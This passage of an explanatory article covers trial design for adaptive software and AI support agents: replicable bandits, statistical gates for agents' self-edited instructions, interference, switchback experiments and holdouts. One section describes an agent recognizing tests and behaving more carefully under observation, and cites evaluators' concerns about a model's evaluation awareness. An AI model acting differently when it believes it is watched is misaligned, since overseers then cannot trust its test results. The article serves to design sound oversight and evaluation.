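| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Real |
| Morning, good brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | Prompts don't help | Real |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Chance |

This is decent evidence that the algorithm learned something, although checking 16 situations makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. Everyone in the trial had the app, so the result isn't evidence that Oralytics improves dental health. The researchers planned a second trial to compare Oralytics with standard care.

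### Why the same algorithm can reach different conclusions

Suppose the support company lets its software learn which opening to use. In the first week, the software splits cases evenly between A and B, and in the second week it gives 90% of cases to whichever did better. Both openings resolve 80% of cases in the first week. In the second week, B resolves only 70%, because customers are tired of sending logs.

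Chance alone decides which opening wins the first week. If A wins, the software resolves 79% of cases in the second week and 79.5% over both weeks. If B wins, it resolves 71% in the second week and 75.5% over both. Two companies could therefore run this trial perfectly and reach different conclusions about the same software. Adding cases to the first week wouldn't help, because one opening would always finish slightly ahead.

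In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen with several common *bandit* algorithms, including Thompson sampling. Bandit algorithms learn by shifting towards actions that have done well. In the researchers' simulations of a similar example, results still varied widely between trials with 100,000 people each.

They call a bandit *replicable* if the odds it uses in separate repetitions of a trial become ever closer as the number of people grows. One way to achieve this is to make the odds change smoothly with the estimated advantage:

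probability of B = m + (1 − 2m) / (1 + exp(−s × estimated advantage of B))

Here m is the lowest probability either option can have, and s controls how sharply the probabilities change with B's estimated advantage. With m at 10% and s at 50, a two-point lead gives B 68% of cases and a two-point deficit gives it 32%. In a large trial of equally good openings, the estimated advantage is close to zero, so in every repetition B gets about half the cases and the support company resolves about 77.5% of cases over the two weeks. The Oralytics researchers used a smoothed version of Thompson sampling for this reason.

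The smooth rule can greatly reduce reward. In one set of simulations with 1,000 people, it earned an average reward of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for a rule that strongly favoured the current leader and 0.05 for choosing at random. But ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time under the smooth rule and only 23% of the time under the rule that favoured the leader. In simulations based on Oralytics, both rules earned about the same reward and the ordinary intervals worked for both. Researchers may not know beforehand which situation they face, so the smooth rule is a sensible precaution when it lowers reward as little as it did in the Oralytics simulations.

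The support company could avoid the problem by letting the software learn first, then freezing it and testing it on new cases. The test result would hold only while the software stayed frozen. To test the learning procedure, the company could run ten separate copies, each learning only from its own customers, and measure how much their results differ.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

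An AI agent can change without anyone retraining its model, by editing its own instructions, tools or stored memories. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that each change should pass a test before the agent keeps it:

1. Freeze the changed version.
2. Run it and the current version on the same fresh cases, none of which played a part in developing the change.
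3. Require at least one main score to improve by a set minimum, and require every protected ability to be non-inferior to a fixed reference version.
4. Check hard requirements, such as permissions, that no score can offset.
5. Give the version limited exposure, still frozen, before making it permanent.

The scores often come from another AI model, which may prefer the new version's style to the old one's. Lonkar therefore uses a second set of cases to compare this grader with a more trusted procedure, such as human reviewers who don't know which version they are judging. With scores between 0 and 1, the lower bound on the true gain is:

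lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here d is the average gain according to the grader on n cases, and w is the average amount by which the grader overstated the gain on m other cases. The chances of error allowed for the two parts are e and c. They shrink with each new candidate, so the total chance of wrongly accepting any of them stays below, say, 5%, no matter how many the agent proposes.

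This protection requires a lot of data. Suppose the company runs three tests on its first candidate and uses 10,000 cases for each part. The square roots then come to 3.3 and 6.5 percentage points, so even with a perfectly fair grader, an observed gain of ten points would barely count as a gain. By Lonkar's conservative calculation, reliably accepting a version that is ten points better than the minimum takes about 85,000 cases per test for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. The company handles only 10,000 cases a month. It also can't ask a customer to bring the same problem to two agents, so the method suits cases that it can replay. For live cases, it would have to assign cases to agents at random and use a different formula.

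A fixed reference version stops small losses from adding up, but it eventually becomes out of date. Lonkar would let the company replace it only after testing the new reference against the old one. The largest loss the tests then allow, compared with the original version, is:

largest allowed loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

The margin for the latest version is ε, and each ρ is the loss allowed at one change of reference. If the margin is five points and each of four changes allows a two-point loss, a protected ability could end up 13 points worse than it began. The sum is valid only if the scoring and the mix of cases stay the same throughout.

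Lonkar has tested the method only in simulation, not on a real agent. In 3,000 simulated series of ten candidates, with a grader that overstated gains by 25 points, the full method accepted no harmful changes, while a version without the grader check accepted at least one in 2,997 series. But when the cases used to check the grader made its bias look much smaller than it was, the full method accepted a harmful change in every series.

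### When the policy competes with itself

Some effects appear only when many cases follow the new policy. Suppose 200 customers ask for a replacement part on Monday, and the warehouse has 100. The old policy orders a part after a day of checks, and the new policy orders one immediately.

| Share given to the new policy | New-policy customers who get a part | Old-policy customers who get a part | Apparent gain |
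|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 of 2 | 98 of 198 | 51 points |
| 50% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 points |
| 100% | 100 of 200 | – | |

The true gain is zero, because 100 customers get a part under either policy. *Interference* of this kind can also hide harm. Suppose the human support desk can take 2,500 cases a month and the old policy hands over 2,000. If a new policy hands over cases twice as often, the desk would receive 2,020 a month at 1% exposure but 4,000 at full exposure, which is 1,500 more than it can take.

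One remedy is to change what the trial randomizes. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, studied a booking website that can test a new design by randomizing either customers or listings. If listings are scarce and nearly all of them sell anyway, randomizing customers can show a large gain that comes only from some customers taking bookings from others, whereas randomizing listings correctly shows almost no difference. In their mathematical model, randomizing the scarcer side is generally best. Randomizing the other side gives a larger sample but generally brings no substantial gain in precision, because the scarce side limits the number of bookings.

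The support company could apply the same idea by splitting its human staff into two teams, one for each policy, sized in proportion to the cases each policy handles. A policy that handed over too many cases would then mostly delay its own customers. But smaller teams cope less well with busy hours, so both policies might look somewhat worse than they would with the full staff.

Another remedy is to randomize groups that rarely affect each other, such as regions with their own stock and staff. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports two Airbnb experiments that did this. The first, on fees, showed that interference was biasing the company's results and that randomizing groups reduced the bias. In the second, on price suggestions for hosts, interference accounted for an estimated 54% of the apparent effect, but the estimate wasn't statistically significant.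 *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) notes that some interference usually remains between groups. Randomizing groups also requires more cases, as with the clinics in ADEPT.

### Switching everyone back and forth

If the company has only one warehouse, it can randomize over time instead, choosing one policy at random each day and using it for every case that day. This is called a *switchback* experiment. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that randomly charges $2 or $2.20 a mile for each block of 1,000 requests. A trial with 20,000 requests then has only 20 independent assignments.

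The effects of one block can also *carry over* into the next, because drivers' locations still depend on the previous fare. If this lasts for 200 requests, the analyst can discard the first 200 of each block, which is a fifth of the data. If it lasts for 1,200, no single block is long enough, so the analyst has to join blocks into pairs and use only the pairs that got the same fare twice. On average that leaves five of the ten pairs. There are only 32 ways to assign the two fares to five pairs, so a two-sided test of the kind Liu and Zhong propose could never give a p-value below about 6%, even after 20,000 requests.

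Longer blocks each leave more usable data but provide fewer random assignments. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to the design. Liu and Zhong also offer a test for how long carryover lasts, but it gives only a minimum. A company that finds no carryover beyond an hour may have too few blocks to detect longer carryover.

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, explain that ride-hailing companies need to use every block well because a new way of matching drivers to passengers typically improves results by only 0.5% to 2%, and experiments often last just a few weeks. They trained a neural network to choose each assignment using everything that had happened so far. Its designs gave more accurate estimates than existing ones in tests on simulated and real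 ride-hailing data. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing*, developed a method that also limits the error when the analyst's model of outcomes is wrong.

A company with several regions can combine both approaches and switch each region separately. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes how to choose assignments in each period so that the two groups of regions have similar past results. To handle carryover, the method compares regions that have stayed on the new policy with regions that have stayed on the old one. It covers carryover that fades after a known number of periods, but not effects that spread between regions.

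### Later users and later harms

The customers who arrive after a release may differ from those in the trial. Suppose the new policy's resolution rate is six percentage points higher than the old policy's on simple tickets but four points lower on billing disputes. If disputes make up 10% of the trial's tickets and simple tickets make up the rest, the average gain is five points. If disputes later make up 40%, the gain falls to two points, even though the new policy performs as before on each kind of ticket.

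The company can correct for this by calculating the gain for each kind of ticket and weighting those gains by the new mix, but only for differences it records. Ghosh and colleagues point out that findings from one release of a health app may not carry over to the next because populations, social conditions and technology change. Gazi and colleagues add that the measurements can also change within a few years, for example if a new watch counts steps differently.

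Customers may also change their behavior in response to the release. If the agent refunds anyone who claims a parcel never arrived, few people will discover this while it handles 1% of cases. Once it handles every case, the trick can spread online within a day. A larger trial or a better first-stage estimate would not have revealed this.

Other harms take longer to appear. A wrong change to a customer's tax details might cause no trouble until the end of the year, long after a one-month check. The company can look for such harms if it keeps following the trial's cases after release. The original random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the comparison becomes harder once customers from the old-policy group start using the new policy for other problems.

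### An agent that can recognize a test

Randomization makes the two groups of cases alike, but an agent may still behave differently after the trial than during it. Suppose the support agent handles 3,000 test cases without a serious failure, but recognizes nine in ten as tests and is more careful with those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it takes a case to be real, and the company wouldn't know which 300 those are. By the rule of three, the agent's serious failure rate in real cases could be as high as 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

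Current models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found such high rates of this awareness that it didn't consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on the model's awareness of evaluations.

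Randomizing within ordinary use removes much of this problem, because the customers are real and a case assigned to the new policy can look exactly like one it would handle after release. The company still has to make sure that nothing else reveals the trial to the agent. The agent's instructions shouldn't mention an experiment, and the software should keep the same logs before and after release. If staff review a random sample of actions, the agent shouldn't be able to tell which ones.

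An early stage can still look different to the agent from a later one. An agent that sees every refund wait for approval, or can't send more than $100, has information about how much the company trusts it. Good behaviour under those limits is weak evidence of how it would behave without them, because it may have been deliberately cautious or may act differently in unfamiliar circumstances. This is another reason to have a separate gate for lifting each limit.

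### Keeping a few cases on the old policy

After release, the company can randomly keep a small share of cases under the old policy. Comparing this *holdout* with the other cases shows whether the new policy is still better, because a difficult month or a change in customers affects both groups. If the old policy would resolve 80% of cases and the new one 85%, the holdout leaves one extra case unresolved for every 20 it contains.

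The table shows how long the company would need to collect data for an 80% chance of detecting that the new policy had become five points worse than the old one, assuming it analyzes the data only once, at the end.

| Holdout | Cases kept on the old policy each month | Extra unresolved cases each month | Time to detect the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 5 months |
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 2.6 months |
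| 5% | 500 | 25 | 1.1 months |

By keeping a holdout on the original policy, the company can also measure the total loss when small losses add up over many updates. If it holds out whole customers instead of single cases, it can see whether people who deal with the new policy are more likely to leave after six months.

The holdout would still miss some harms. If the new policy overloads the human desk, customers in the holdout also wait longer, so the difference between the groups may not change. To measure this effect, the company would have to return whole regions or randomly chosen weeks to the old policy. A holdout of 100 cases a month is also far too small to compare rates of rare failures, and it can't reveal a failure that nobody notices.

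The company also has to pay to maintain the old policy's software and make sure staff still know how to work with it. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the holdout ends. For support tickets, an early warning may justify ten extra unresolved cases a month. For a treatment that has clearly reduced deaths, a permanent holdout would deny some patients care known to be better. Researchers could instead keep some patients on the last version shown to work each time a new update is released.
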